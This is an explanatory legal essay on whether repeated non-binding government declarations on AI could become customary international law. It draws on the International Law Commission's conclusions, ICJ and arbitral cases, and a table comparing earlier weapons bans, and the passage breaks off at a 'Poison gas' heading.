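# Can repeated declarations on AI become customary international law?

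## What is customary international law, and what can a declaration add to it?

Customary international law, or custom for short, is the body of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. It works alongside treaties, which are written and bind only the states that join them. Custom governs some important fields of international law that still have few or no treaties, as well as questions that treaties leave open and the dealings of states that stayed outside a treaty.

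Governments also make many written commitments to each other that they do not intend to be legally binding, so a state that disregards one breaks no law. Lawyers call these commitments soft law, and they include declarations, statements of principles and most resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly. Much of what governments have jointly declared about artificial intelligence since 2019 is soft law, including a long series of texts on keeping people in control of the use of force. Whether repeating such commitments could make them binding depends on how customary law forms, and lawyers have a fairly settled test for that.

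The test for customary international law comes from Article 38(1)(b) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. It lists as a source of law "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". A committee of jurists proposed the phrase in 1920 for the ICJ's predecessor, and the drafters of the ICJ Statute kept it in 1945. Critics have called it imprecise, arguing that practice is evidence of custom and not the other way round, but most lawyers agree that it captures the two requirements for custom. States must generally behave in a certain way, and they must do so in the belief that the law requires or permits it, not merely that it is wise, polite or convenient. This belief is called *opinio juris*.

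From 2012 to 2018, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, worked out how to apply those few words. Its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) contains sixteen short conclusions, each with a commentary. The General Assembly took note of them in December 2018 and drew states' attention to them, according to the Commission's official history of the project, *Identification of customary international law* (2026). The conclusions are not binding, but they carry weight because they follow what courts and governments were mostly doing already.

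The commentary gives the red carpet rolled out for a visiting president as an example of practice without law. Governments everywhere do this, but none believes the law requires it, so a president who didn't get one would have a grievance but no legal claim. If the host's police arrested the president, however, the visitor's government would protest that the host had broken the law, because states accept that a serving head of state is immune from arrest abroad. Rolling out the carpet and refraining from arrest are both widespread and consistent practices, but states regard only the latter as a legal obligation.

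### What counts as practice

States make custom, so the Commission looks first to what states do. The conduct of any part of the state can count, including ministries, parliaments, courts and armed forces. An international organisation's own acts can count in some cases, most clearly where member states have given it exclusive powers, as they have to the European Union in certain fields. Companies, campaign groups, armed groups and private individuals cannot add to practice themselves, but they can prompt states to do something that counts. The Commission puts even the official appeals of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body most closely associated with the laws of war, in that category. So an AI company's pledge about its own models is not practice, but a statute that compels the company to keep the pledge is.

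State practice includes words as well as deeds. The Commission's list of examples runs from diplomatic notes and votes on resolutions to statutes, court judgments and the deployment of weapons, and no item on it outranks another in the abstract. Two limits matter for military subjects. Other states must know of the conduct, so a classified targeting procedure does not count until they learn of it. Inaction counts only when it is deliberate, so it does not count when a state has never used a weapon because it cannot build one.

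Prohibitions are hard to prove because the practice behind them consists largely of states doing nothing. The ICJ's predecessor faced this problem in the *Lotus* case of 1927, which concerned a collision on the high seas. France argued that states seldom prosecuted foreign sailors over such accidents. The judges answered that even if this were true, it would show only that states had often abstained, not that they felt a duty to.

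An investigator also has to assess each state's record as a whole. In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy over state immunity, the ICJ concluded that Greek practice, taken together, contradicted Italy's argument. The Greek supreme court had once held, as Italy argued, that immunity did not cover the acts of armed forces in an armed conflict. But the Greek government had refused to enforce that judgment, a special Greek court had taken the opposite view, and the supreme court itself later changed course. If a state endorses a principle in one forum and ignores it in another, its record may likewise count for less.

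The practice must also be general. In the ICJ's words, it should be "both extensive and virtually uniform". The International Law Commission sets no minimum number of states. Not every state has to take part, but those that do should represent different regions and interests, and should include states that had a chance to apply the rule. They must also include the specially affected states, meaning those the rule affects most, such as coastal and flag states for a rule on navigation.

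State practice must be consistent, but not perfectly so. In a 1951 dispute between Britain and Norway over fishing waters, the ICJ found no general rule that the closing line across a bay could be at most ten miles long, because some states used that limit and others used different ones. But in Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, the Court did not require perfect conformity. It added that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule and then defends itself by pleading an exception. This matters for any rule about war, because violations are common. The practice doesn't have to last for any minimum period, but some time must pass, and the Commission says "there is no such thing as 'instant custom'".

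### What shows acceptance as law

A second case about passage and permission shows that consistent practice does not by itself prove a legal duty. Portugal once held several enclaves inside India, and for years its troops and armed police crossed Indian territory to reach them, with permission first from the British and later from India. Portugal claimed a right of passage, arguing that the authorities had always given permission. In 1960 the ICJ held that India had no duty to let the troops cross, because troops who must ask permission each time have no right of passage, even if permission is always granted.

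The clearest evidence of opinio juris is an official public statement that international law permits, requires or forbids something. Military manuals, government legal opinions, court pleadings and protests at another state's conduct can all provide such evidence. So can legislation, especially if the government said at the time that international law required it. The same sources can also count against a rule. If a state follows a supposed rule but declares that no such rule exists, the declaration may cancel the effect of its compliance.

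The Commission treats a state's failure to object as acceptance only if the state knew of the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and the practice called for a response, usually because it hurt the state's interests. A sense of obligation is also a more likely explanation than convenience when a state acts against its clear interests or at real expense.

A state's compliance with a treaty it has joined is weak evidence that it accepts a rule as customary law, because the treaty already requires the conduct. If a state follows the same provision without having joined, and offers no other reason, that may well show that it regards the rule as law for everyone. Acceptance need not be unanimous either. The Commission asks for it to be broad and representative, with little or no objection. A state that objects openly and consistently while the rule is forming, called a persistent objector,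 is not bound by the rule if it forms.

### The same words, counted twice

Suppose a hundred governments sign a declaration that people must control every decision to use force. Signing is official conduct, and the International Law Commission counts conduct in connection with such texts as state practice. The wording may also be evidence of what the signatories believe the law to be. If signing can satisfy both requirements for custom, practice and belief, a new rule could form within days, even if no army had changed how it operates.

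In conclusion 3, the International Law Commission requires an investigator to establish each element of custom separately, without inferring one from the other. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the Commission allows the same document to be used as evidence of both elements. Its example is a national court judgment, which is an act of the state and may also explain that custom required the outcome. An official report can likewise be evidence of both.

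Two later remarks by the Commission limit how far statements alone can meet the test. The first is that statements are often more useful as evidence of legal conviction than as instances of practice. The second is that resolutions need to be supported by other evidence, in particular evidence of whether states observe the alleged rule. If practice is "absent, different or inconsistent", a provision in a resolution cannot be evidence of custom. The Commission also accepts, however, that practice may sometimes consist entirely of verbal acts, such as diplomatic protests. But fighting, unlike protesting, is not done with words, so it is hard to see how a rule about the conduct of armies could rest on declarations alone, even if no one can say exactly how much conduct it would require.

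The Commission allows an investigator to start with a written text instead of conduct, if the text seems to express a widespread legal conviction, and then check whether practice matches it. This order suits AI, where the texts came early.

### What a resolution can do

Conclusion 12 deals with resolutions, a term the Commission uses for any act that states adopt in an international organisation or at an intergovernmental conference, whatever its title and whether or not it is binding. This includes both summit declarations and General Assembly resolutions. General Assembly resolutions deserve special attention because nearly every state takes part. Texts from smaller gatherings usually carry less weight.

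A resolution cannot by itself create a rule of custom. The commentary applies this to a series of resolutions too, so repeating declarations on AI is not enough to create one. But a resolution can be evidence that a rule exists or of what it contains, and it can help a rule develop by prompting states to act on it. A series of resolutions may also show opinio juris building up over time. A provision reflects custom only if it can be shown to match a general practice accepted as law.

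A declaration's strength as evidence of customary law depends first on its wording. A resolution that claims to declare existing international law is far stronger evidence than one that calls a practice desirable. Lawyers consider the preamble as well as the operative paragraphs, and look at which terms the negotiators chose and avoided. If an early draft had "shall" and the final text has "should", someone probably insisted on the change.

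The debates come next, especially the explanations of vote, which are short statements that delegations make just before or after adoption to put their reasons on record. A government may vote for a text and explain that it sees no legal obligation in it. Such a vote counts towards the majority but is evidence against opinio juris.

The Commission calls both the size of the majority and any opposition "critical". Negative votes, abstentions and decisions to step aside from a consensus may all be evidence that states do not accept the text as law, and the Commission thinks a resolution that attracts negative votes or abstentions is unlikely to reflect custom. Disagreement over one paragraph can disqualify that paragraph as evidence of custom without disqualifying the others. The reason for this caution is that governments vote for resolutions for political reasons, and lawyers usually review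 a resolution less closely than a treaty.

### Codifying, crystallising, generating

A written rule can codify, crystallise or generate custom, depending on how far the custom had developed when the rule was written. The Commission sets out these three relations for treaties in conclusion 11 and applies much of the same reasoning to resolutions. The imagined declaration on human control would codify custom if armies already kept people in control because they thought the law required it. It would crystallise custom if such a rule were only starting to emerge and states then settled on the declaration's version. It would generate custom if nobody had thought of human control as a legal duty before the declaration, but states afterwards began to act on it as law.

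Claims that a text codified, crystallised or generated a customary rule each need different proof. To show codification, an investigator looks at what the negotiators said they were doing, but must still find the state practice. To show crystallisation, the investigator must establish that states accepted that particular formulation and acted accordingly. The Commission warns that generation should not be assumed lightly, and the ICJ set out the conditions for it in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969.

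West Germany was in dispute with Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the seabed between them. The Danes and the Dutch wanted a line at equal distance from the coasts, a method that a 1958 convention provided for. West Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it, so its neighbours argued, among other things, that the method had since become custom. The Court laid down what they would have to show:

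- The provision must have "a fundamentally norm creating character", at least potentially. That is, it must be the sort of statement that could serve as a general rule of law.
- State practice must be extensive and virtually uniform in the sense of the provision, and must include the practice of specially affected states. A short period is no bar in itself.
- The practice must occur in a way that shows a general recognition that a legal obligation is involved.

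The Court rejected the Danish and Dutch argument. It doubted that the provision was the kind that could become a general rule, because the convention required neighbouring states to seek agreement first, made an exception for undefined "special circumstances" and let states opt out by reservation. The two governments had also cited about fifteen boundaries drawn by the method, but many belonged to states that had joined the convention or soon would, and there was no evidence that the other states had felt legally bound to use the method.

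Soft law often has trouble meeting the first condition because governments keep it vague so that everyone can sign. A promise to use AI "responsibly" gives a court very little to apply. Non-binding texts do avoid one difficulty with treaties, whose parties may be acting only because the treaty binds them. But governments that follow a non-binding text may be doing so to keep a political promise, which is not evidence of opinio juris.

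### What changes if a declaration becomes custom

A declaration's rules gain considerable force if they become custom, because custom binds even states that never signed the text or attended the conference. The consequences of a breach also change. Mathias Forteau, the French member of the International Law Commission who leads its current study of non-binding agreements, wrote in his first report in 2024 that breaking such an agreement does not engage a state's international responsibility, and that nobody seems to dispute this. An injured state may respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as recalling an ambassador. It may not take countermeasures, which would be illegal if they did not answer another state's illegal act. A breach of custom does engage responsibility, so the state must stop the breach and make good the harm, and the breach can justify countermeasures.

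Custom is also much harder to leave. Forteau had no doubt that participants can revoke a non-binding agreement at any time, though he wondered whether good faith might rule out doing so arbitrarily. A state cannot withdraw from a customary rule in this way, and objecting after the rule has formed does not exempt it.

### Where the Commission's work stands in 2026

The 2018 conclusions deal with soft law only as possible evidence of custom. In 2023 the Commission took up non-binding agreements as a separate topic. Progress has been slow, partly because the UN's funding crisis shortened the 2025 session and delayed a full debate until this year. The Commission has provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. They define a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement, between states or international organisations, that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has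 no other binding effect under international law.

The words "as such" are there because these agreements might still have other kinds of legal relevance, which the Commission would take up at later sessions. Fife (2026) explained this in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* when he presented the drafts as chair of the drafting committee. Whether an agreement binds depends on what the participants intended. An express statement in the text that it is not binding is "normally" enough to show that they did not intend it to bind, unless, for example, other clauses contradict the statement.

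It is not yet clear how many AI declarations the project will cover. In his 2024 report to the Commission, Forteau wanted to focus on texts in which states make commitments and to leave out joint statements that only announce a position. He also leaned toward excluding acts adopted at intergovernmental conferences, but was unsure about broad declarations, which he thought might be worth studying. The Commission's main guidance on General Assembly resolutions is still conclusion 12, from 2018.

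The Commission has so far adopted nothing new on custom itself. Forteau's 2024 list of effects worth examining included the possibility that non-binding agreements reflect a customary rule or help to crystallise one. Members debated such effects this spring. Santalova, who assisted the Russian member, reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that some found the idea of legal implications for non-legally binding agreements paradoxical. Others answered that these agreements do not exist in a legal vacuum, and included the formation of custom among their examples. In *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Oyarzábal (2026) complained of the slow pace but also asked his fellow members to stick to established law and treat such effects in general terms. He feared that the Commission, in pursuing clarity,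 might deprive states of an instrument they use more and more.

From 26 October, governments could comment on the Commission's work at meetings of the General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, which are listed in its *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Forteau is due to propose draft conclusions on legal effects in his next report, in 2027.

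## How have courts treated declarations that were not binding?

The International Law Commission drew much of its guidance on resolutions from a handful of cases, which are less consistent than the guidance. Judges have sometimes treated a single non-binding text as strong evidence of custom and sometimes found decades of texts on one subject insufficient. Most of the examples come from the ICJ, which decides disputes between states in judgments that bind the parties and answers legal questions from UN bodies in advisory opinions. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and other courts generally treat them as authoritative.

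### Votes as evidence of belief

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984 for mining its ports and arming the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force, but the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with an exception for disputes arising under multilateral treaties, so the judges could not rule on breaches of the Charter. They could rule on the use of force only if customary law contained a similar prohibition.

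The ICJ (1986) found the necessary opinio juris largely in non-binding texts, chiefly the Declaration on Friendly Relations, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1970 as resolution 2625. The declaration lists duties such as refraining from force and from intervention in other states. The Court inferred, "with all due caution", that governments agreeing to it had accepted these rules as valid in themselves and were not just repeating their Charter promises. It found further support in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of political commitments between the Western and Soviet blocs, and in a 1928 resolution of American states condemning aggression. The United States had itself argued, earlier in the case, that Article 2(4) of the Charter was customary law.

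When the United States voted for a 1965 declaration against intervention, its delegate called the declaration "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". The Court acknowledged the remark but gave it little weight, because the 1970 declaration repeated the essentials of the earlier text and the American delegate had made no similar remark about the later one. A government that joins many overlapping declarations would therefore be wise to repeat its caveat every time.

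The judges also insisted that the parties' agreement on the rules was not enough, and that the Court had to satisfy itself that practice confirmed them. Yet it cited very little supporting practice. It called the practice behind non-intervention "established and substantial" without listing any, and spent most of its effort on conduct that seemed to contradict the rule. States had often backed rebels abroad, so the Court examined how they had justified it. American officials had sometimes cited another country's ideology or the size of its arsenal, but the judges classed these justifications as statements of policy, not claims about law. In legal argument the United States relied only on collective self-defence, an exception the existing rules already contained. Since no state had claimed a new right to intervene, the Court treated the interventions as breaches that did not weaken the old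 rule. It held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had violated the customary rules against force and intervention.

One judge in the majority, Roberto Ago, doubted that accepting such resolutions could be conclusive proof of a shared legal belief. Michael Wood, the British lawyer who led the Commission's project on custom, collected this and other doubts in his *Third report on identification of customary international law* (2015). The legal scholar A. M. Weisburd objected that a vote can show opinio juris only if it commits the state to the view that the rule is binding, and that it is unclear how a non-binding vote can commit a state to anything. But a remark can be evidence of what the speaker believes without being binding. A more practical worry is that delegates have less reason to vote carefully when they know the vote will have no consequences. Martti Koskenniemi, a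 Finnish international lawyer, points out that a government may vote yes to please an ally, to give in to a powerful state or to embarrass a rival.

### Two resolutions, eleven months apart

In December 1960 the General Assembly declared that all peoples have the right to self-determination, and in November 1961 it declared that using nuclear weapons violates the UN Charter. Neither resolution was binding. The Assembly returned to both subjects repeatedly, and the ICJ eventually reached opposite conclusions about what each had contributed to custom.

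The nuclear resolution, number 1653, passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The Assembly recalled it in many later resolutions, and in 1994 it asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Governments that argued it never does relied on those resolutions and on the fact that nobody had used the weapons since 1945. They also argued that the resolutions only applied existing rules of war to a new weapon, so states that voted against them were still bound by those rules.

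In its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the ICJ accepted that a series of resolutions may show opinio juris evolving gradually, but it found that the UN General Assembly's resolutions had not established opinio juris against the use of nuclear weapons. Several of the resolutions had drawn large numbers of negative votes and abstentions, and their focus had sometimes shifted to related matters. Their wording ranged from "a direct violation of the Charter" to the much weaker "should be prohibited". The Court also considered the first of these resolutions, from 1961, in which the Assembly had applied general rules about warfare to nuclear weapons. If a specific ban had existed, the Court observed, the Assembly could simply have cited it. The Assembly's yearly requests for a convention banning the use of nuclear weapons were further evidence that no ban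 existed, because they showed that most governments wanted to take a step they had not yet taken.

State practice did not establish a prohibition either. The nuclear powers and their allies said that they had always reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence, and that the occasion had fortunately never arisen. Some had promised by treaty not to use them in Latin America, for example, but had reserved the right to do so in certain circumstances, and the other parties had not objected. The Court declined to pronounce on the policy of deterrence, but it noted that states were deeply divided over the legal significance of fifty years of non-use. It also saw a tension between a "nascent" legal conviction against using the weapons and a still strong adherence to deterrence. It therefore found no customary rule against the use of nuclear weapons as such.

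The general law of armed conflict still applied. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to that law, although the Court could not reach a definite conclusion about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The governments that had called the resolutions a restatement of older rules therefore got part of what they wanted, but from those rules rather than from the resolutions. Judge Weeramantry, who dissented, gave the resolutions more weight and thought that a steady stream of them provided important reinforcement.

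Resolution 1514, on self-determination, came before the Court in a dispute over the Chagos Archipelago, a group of islands in the Indian Ocean. Britain had detached the islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. In 2017 the General Assembly asked the Court whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. The answer depended on whether a right to self-determination covering a colony's whole territory was already part of customary law between 1965 and 1968. Some governments told the Court that it was not.

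The ICJ (2019) held that resolution 1514, though formally a recommendation, declared a customary right. The resolution passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions. The abstaining states included Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and Spain, which had the most colonies to lose. Under the reasoning of the nuclear opinion, these abstentions might have counted heavily against the resolution. But the judges noted that no state taking part in the vote had contested the right itself, and that some had abstained because they thought putting it into effect would take time. The resolution was also worded as law, affirming that all peoples "have the right" to self-determination and calling any attempt to break up a country's territory incompatible with the Charter.

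The Court had plenty of other evidence. The Charter made self-determination one of the purposes of the UN, and the Assembly had affirmed the right several times in the 1950s. Eighteen countries gained independence in 1960, and the peoples of 28 more territories followed during the decade. Nobody had shown the judges a case in which a UN body accepted that a colonial power could lawfully split off part of a colony in order to keep it, and in December 1965 the Assembly had invited Britain not to dismember Mauritius. The Court concluded that the decolonisation of Mauritius was not lawfully completed and that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible (ICJ, press summary of *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius*, 2019).

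Some of this evidence came too late to be fully convincing. The judges cited the two human rights covenants of 1966 and the 1970 declaration, but Britain had detached the Chagos Islands in 1965. They said they could rely on later instruments that confirm existing rules, but whether the rule already existed was the point in dispute. The decolonization of 1960 to 1965 is much better evidence. It also explains most of the difference between the Chagos and nuclear weapons opinions. The colonial powers abstained and then let most of their colonies go, whereas the nuclear powers kept their arsenals, however they had voted.

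### Counting votes and weighing them

A very large majority in the General Assembly can still leave out the states whose money or conduct is at issue. This became a serious problem in the 1970s, when developing countries had the votes to pass almost anything. Aniruddha Rajput, an Indian lawyer, recalled in a 2018 debate at the International Law Commission that developing states in those years had claimed that nearly all the Assembly's resolutions had the value of customary law, while legal writers tried to dismiss the resolutions as exhortation.

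Libya nationalised the assets of several foreign oil companies in 1973 and 1974, and Texaco and a partner took Libya to arbitration under their concession contracts. Libya refused to take part, but it had argued in a memorandum that recent resolutions made nationalisation a matter for its own law. In 1977 the sole arbitrator, the French lawyer René-Jean Dupuy, compared two UN General Assembly resolutions. Resolution 1803 of 1962, which passed by 87 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions, recognised a state's right to nationalise but required appropriate compensation in accordance with international law. The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States of 1974, which passed by 120 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions, referred disputes over compensation to the nationalising state's own laws and courts.

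The 1974 resolution received more votes in favour than the 1962 one, but Dupuy also considered which states had cast them. The 1962 majority included many developing countries and several of the industrialised countries whose companies invested abroad, including the United States. In 1974 most of the industrialised market economies voted against or abstained. Dupuy concluded that the 1962 resolution reflected customary law and that the disputed part of the 1974 resolution was a political statement, at most a proposal for future law. He ordered Libya to carry out the contracts.

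That same year, another arbitrator gave the Assembly's resolutions more weight in a parallel case that the Libyan American Oil Company brought over its own concessions. In a passage that Wood quotes, he found that the resolutions, even if they were not a unanimous source of law, were "evidence of the recent dominant trend of international opinion". He awarded the company compensation and did not order Libya to restore its concessions. The two arbitrators read the same votes quite differently, and neither award binds anyone outside its case. But later writers have mostly sided with Dupuy on the method. Alan Boyle and Christine Chinkin, whom Wood also quotes, say that a resolution may have little effect if even a few states oppose it and those states are the ones most immediately affected.

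### Filling in a duty that already exists

In environmental cases, judges have mostly used non-binding texts to work out what an accepted duty requires, which is easier than proving a new rule. The basic duty goes back at least to 1941, when an arbitral tribunal held that Canada could not let fumes from a smelter damage property in the United States. In 1949 the ICJ said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. Over time this became a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm to other states. The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must make a proper effort but does not break the law merely because harm occurs.

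In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river that forms their border. The ICJ held in 2010 that general international law now required an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project risked significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. It said the practice had gained wide acceptance among states in recent years, but cited no examples. Argentina had relied on guidelines that the UN Environment Programme issued in 1987. The judges noted that these were not binding, and took them into account only because the river treaty referred both countries to the guidance of international technical bodies. The guidelines were still of little use because they set no minimum content for an assessment, which the Court left to each state. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the joint river commission before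 authorising the mills, but not its duty to protect the river.

The precautionary approach has moved towards custom more slowly. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international tribunal for the law of the sea, advised on what states owe when they sponsor deep-sea mining. The mining regulations already required precaution and referred to Principle 15, and the Chamber held that they had turned a non-binding statement into a binding obligation for those who mine under them. Outside the regulations, almost twenty years after Rio, the Chamber found only that the growing number of treaties and other instruments using the Rio wording had started a "trend" towards making precaution part of custom.

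In its climate opinion of July 2025, the ICJ did not declare precaution a separate customary rule either. It agreed with the Chamber that precaution is an integral part of due diligence, and said that precaution guides states in meeting the duty to prevent harm. Most participating governments accepted that this duty existed, but some argued that it covered only direct harm across a border, not a global process to which every state contributes. The Court rejected this argument by citing its earlier nuclear opinion, which had described the duty as extending to areas beyond national control.

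The same opinion is the Court's fullest account so far of the legal effects non-binding texts can have. Its examples are the decisions of the yearly conferences of the parties to the climate treaties, which are binding only where a treaty makes them so. These decisions can settle what a treaty means. The Paris Agreement speaks of holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but the parties emphasized 1.5°C in decisions of 2021 and 2023, so the Court treated that figure as the agreed primary goal. Conference decisions and recommended technical standards can also help show what due diligence requires. Conference decisions may also be evidence of custom to the extent that they reflect practice and express opinio juris, which the Court said must be decided separately for each text.

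Only the last of these uses requires a declaration to pass the test for custom. If a general duty of care already applied, a declaration on AI could likewise help define it long before anyone could show a customary rule about AI.

The United Nations text also contains two findings that are in tension. The Court held that states have a customary duty to co-operate in protecting the environment, citing the 1970 declaration, principles from the Stockholm and Rio declarations, the climate treaties and "the related practice of States", which it did not describe at that point. But it did not say that the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment was custom, although it called that right essential to the enjoyment of other human rights. The General Assembly had recognised the right in 2022 by 161 votes to none, with eight abstentions, in a resolution the Court called evidence that states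 accept the right, and more than a hundred states had it in their constitutions or legislation.

### Declarations before national judges

National courts face the same question when someone brings a claim under international law. In the United States, foreigners can do this under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets them sue for wrongs that violate the law of nations. Its best-known case began in Paraguay in 1976, when a police inspector, Américo Peña-Irala, tortured to death the 17-year-old son of Joel Filártiga, a doctor who opposed the government. The family found the inspector living in New York and sued him there.

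In 1980 the federal appeals court in New York held that official torture violated customary international law. It relied on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948 without a dissenting vote, and on a 1975 declaration against torture. The judges adopted the reasoning of a 1962 UN legal memorandum, according to which a solemn declaration creates a strong expectation that states will abide by it. As practice gradually justifies that expectation, states may come to recognise the declaration as binding. As evidence of practice, the court cited human rights treaties that prohibited torture, more than fifty national constitutions that did so expressly or in substance, and the State Department's statement that no government claimed a right to torture. Some governments did torture people, but they denied it. The ruling allowed the case to go ahead, and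 the victim's family later won a judgment of about $10 million, which they never collected.

The US Supreme Court was less receptive in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). American officials suspected Humberto Álvarez-Machaín, a Mexican doctor, of helping drug traffickers torture an American agent, and had him abducted in Mexico and flown to Texas. After his acquittal, he sued José Francisco Sosa, one of the Mexicans involved, for arbitrary arrest, citing the same Universal Declaration. The Court said that the Declaration does not impose legal obligations by itself. It also required a claimant to show a norm as widely accepted and clearly defined as the few that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century, such as the ban on piracy. The Court found that many constitutions prohibited arbitrary detention, but only in general terms, and that no settled rule covered an illegal detention of less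 than a day followed by a transfer to lawful authorities.

The justices in *Sosa* cited *Filártiga* with approval and did not overrule it. The outcomes differed partly because the Court in *Sosa* was deciding when American judges may allow a private lawsuit, and it had reasons for caution unrelated to custom. The other reason is that Álvarez-Machaín needed a more specific rule. Everyone agreed that the police inspector in *Filártiga* had committed torture, but Álvarez-Machaín needed a rule detailed enough to cover a detention of a few hours, and neither the Declaration nor the constitutions contained one.

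A court in Cambodia had trouble establishing the details of customary law even on torture. It was trying Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, who ran a Khmer Rouge prison in the 1970s, and it needed a definition of torture that was already customary law at the time. The 1975 declaration contained one, but according to Wood, the appeal judges held in 2012 that a non-binding resolution was not enough and that they needed more evidence that its definition had been customary law.

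### Do the judges look for practice?

The ICJ tells others to examine practice and belief, but it often announces a rule itself in a sentence or two. In a 2015 article in the *European Journal of International Law*, the German international lawyer Stefan Talmon distinguished induction, in which judges infer a rule from instances of practice and belief, from deduction, in which they derive it from a broader principle. He found that the Court uses both methods but most often simply asserts that the rule exists. *Pulp Mills* fits this description, and so does the 2025 finding on the duty to co-operate. The objection is partly about the Court's power, because governments cannot check whether it has identified an existing rule or created a new one if judges do not show their evidence.

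In a reply to Talmon the same year, Omri Sender and Michael Wood argued that brief reasons do not prove that the judges skipped the enquiry, and that the Court has consistently held to the two-element test. Peter Tomka, the Court's president at the time, had explained in 2013 that the judges had never found it necessary to survey practice afresh for every rule. He said they used the best and most convenient evidence available, which was often a text that states or the International Law Commission had already worked out with care.

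The defence is most persuasive where nobody disputes the rule. Argentina and Uruguay agreed that an impact assessment was necessary, so a long survey of practice would have settled nothing between them. The defence is weaker where the parties disagree, or where the Court goes beyond what they agreed. In the 2018 debate at the International Law Commission, members differed over how far to rely on deduction. Rajput urged extreme care, because national courts would use the Commission's work to identify custom. He thought that relying too heavily on the deductive reasoning in the nuclear opinion could upset the balance of the two-element test. Claudio Grossman Guiloff, the Chilean member, was less concerned. He said that legal theory did not exclude deduction and that lawyers only needed to define its limits more precisely. The Commission's final commentary allows cautious use of deduction as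 an aid, mainly where a possible rule operates against the background of more general customary rules.

Talmon's criticism offers little help to anyone who hopes a declaration will become law. The rules the Court has dealt with briefly are mostly ones that few governments contested. When states were directly and persistently split over nuclear weapons, the Court examined the votes, the wording and the military policies, and found no customary rule.

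### What made the texts count

No court has published a checklist, but a handful of features recur in the cases where a non-binding text helped to prove custom.

Repetition is the weakest factor in deciding whether declarations reflect custom. A series of declarations is stronger evidence when the wording becomes firmer or states drop their objections, as happened with non-intervention between 1965 and 1970. If the same states vote no every year, each new resolution adds to the record of disagreement.

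Normative wording matters more. A text has to state a right or a duty, preferably as existing law, and in terms definite enough for a judge to apply. The Institute of International Law, a learned society, concluded in 1987 that references to international law in a resolution, or their deliberate omission, are relevant but not decisive. If the text also calls for a future treaty, that can weaken the case that it reflects existing law, because it suggests that the drafters thought the law still had a gap.

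A near-unanimous vote helps show that a declaration reflects custom, but vote totals can mislead. Resolution 1514 had nine abstentions and the resolution on a healthy environment had eight, yet the Court drew a firm conclusion about custom only from Resolution 1514. Judges consider which states withheld support and why. They can overlook an abstention over timing much more easily than a denial that the rule exists.

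A non-binding declaration is probably most likely to carry weight in court when it is linked to an existing rule. The resolutions on force and self-determination drew on the UN Charter, and the environmental declarations drew on an old duty of care. But a judge may then apply the older rule alone, in which case the new text adds little.

The last feature is conforming practice, and a good text can reduce how much of it a court demands. Hugh Thirlway, a former senior official of the ICJ, thinks that a resolution declaring the law may need only "comparatively slight" evidence of practice. Courts have also accepted different things as practice, including the independence of colonies, constitutional bans on torture, and the excuses of governments that broke a rule. But some evidence is still needed, and the states whose behaviour a ban on nuclear weapons would have changed went on planning to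 use them.

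## Which earlier rules on weapons and new technology became custom, and which did not?

Governments have been agreeing to give up particular weapons since 1868, when seventeen of them renounced small exploding bullets in a declaration at St Petersburg. Most of the early texts were treaties, even those called declarations, and bound only the states that joined. Their rules bind other states only if they later became custom. The rules on outer space and cyberspace began with non-binding texts, so they are closer to the AI declarations. But the weapons rules better show what armies do when a rule restricts them.

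| Subject | First text | Practice since | Reaction to breaches | Main military powers | Custom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Hague declaration, 1899 | Mass use in 1915–18, much rarer later | Condemnation, and denial by the accused | Accept the ban | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | CCW protocol, 1995 | No confirmed use in war | No test so far | Accept the ban | Probably |
| Outer space | General Assembly declaration, 1963 | Satellites pass freely over every country | Rejection of claims to own parts of space | Shaped the rules together | Yes, for the core principles |
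| Bombing from the air | Hague declaration, 1899 | Bombing in every major war since 1911 | Protest, then imitation | Mostly refused the ban | No, though limits on targets came later |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | London treaty, 1930 | Both sides sank ships without warning in 1939–45 | A finding of guilt without a penalty | Accepted the rule, then broke it | In part |
| Anti-personnel mines | Ottawa treaty, 1997 | Decline, then renewed use | Regret and stigma | Stayed outside | No general ban |
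| Cluster munitions | Dublin convention, 2008 | Heavy use in Ukraine | Regret and stigma | Stayed outside | No |
| State conduct in cyberspace | UN expert report, 2015 | Repeated attacks on civilian systems | Public blame, seldom in precise legal terms | Agreed, on a voluntary basis | No |

### Poison gas

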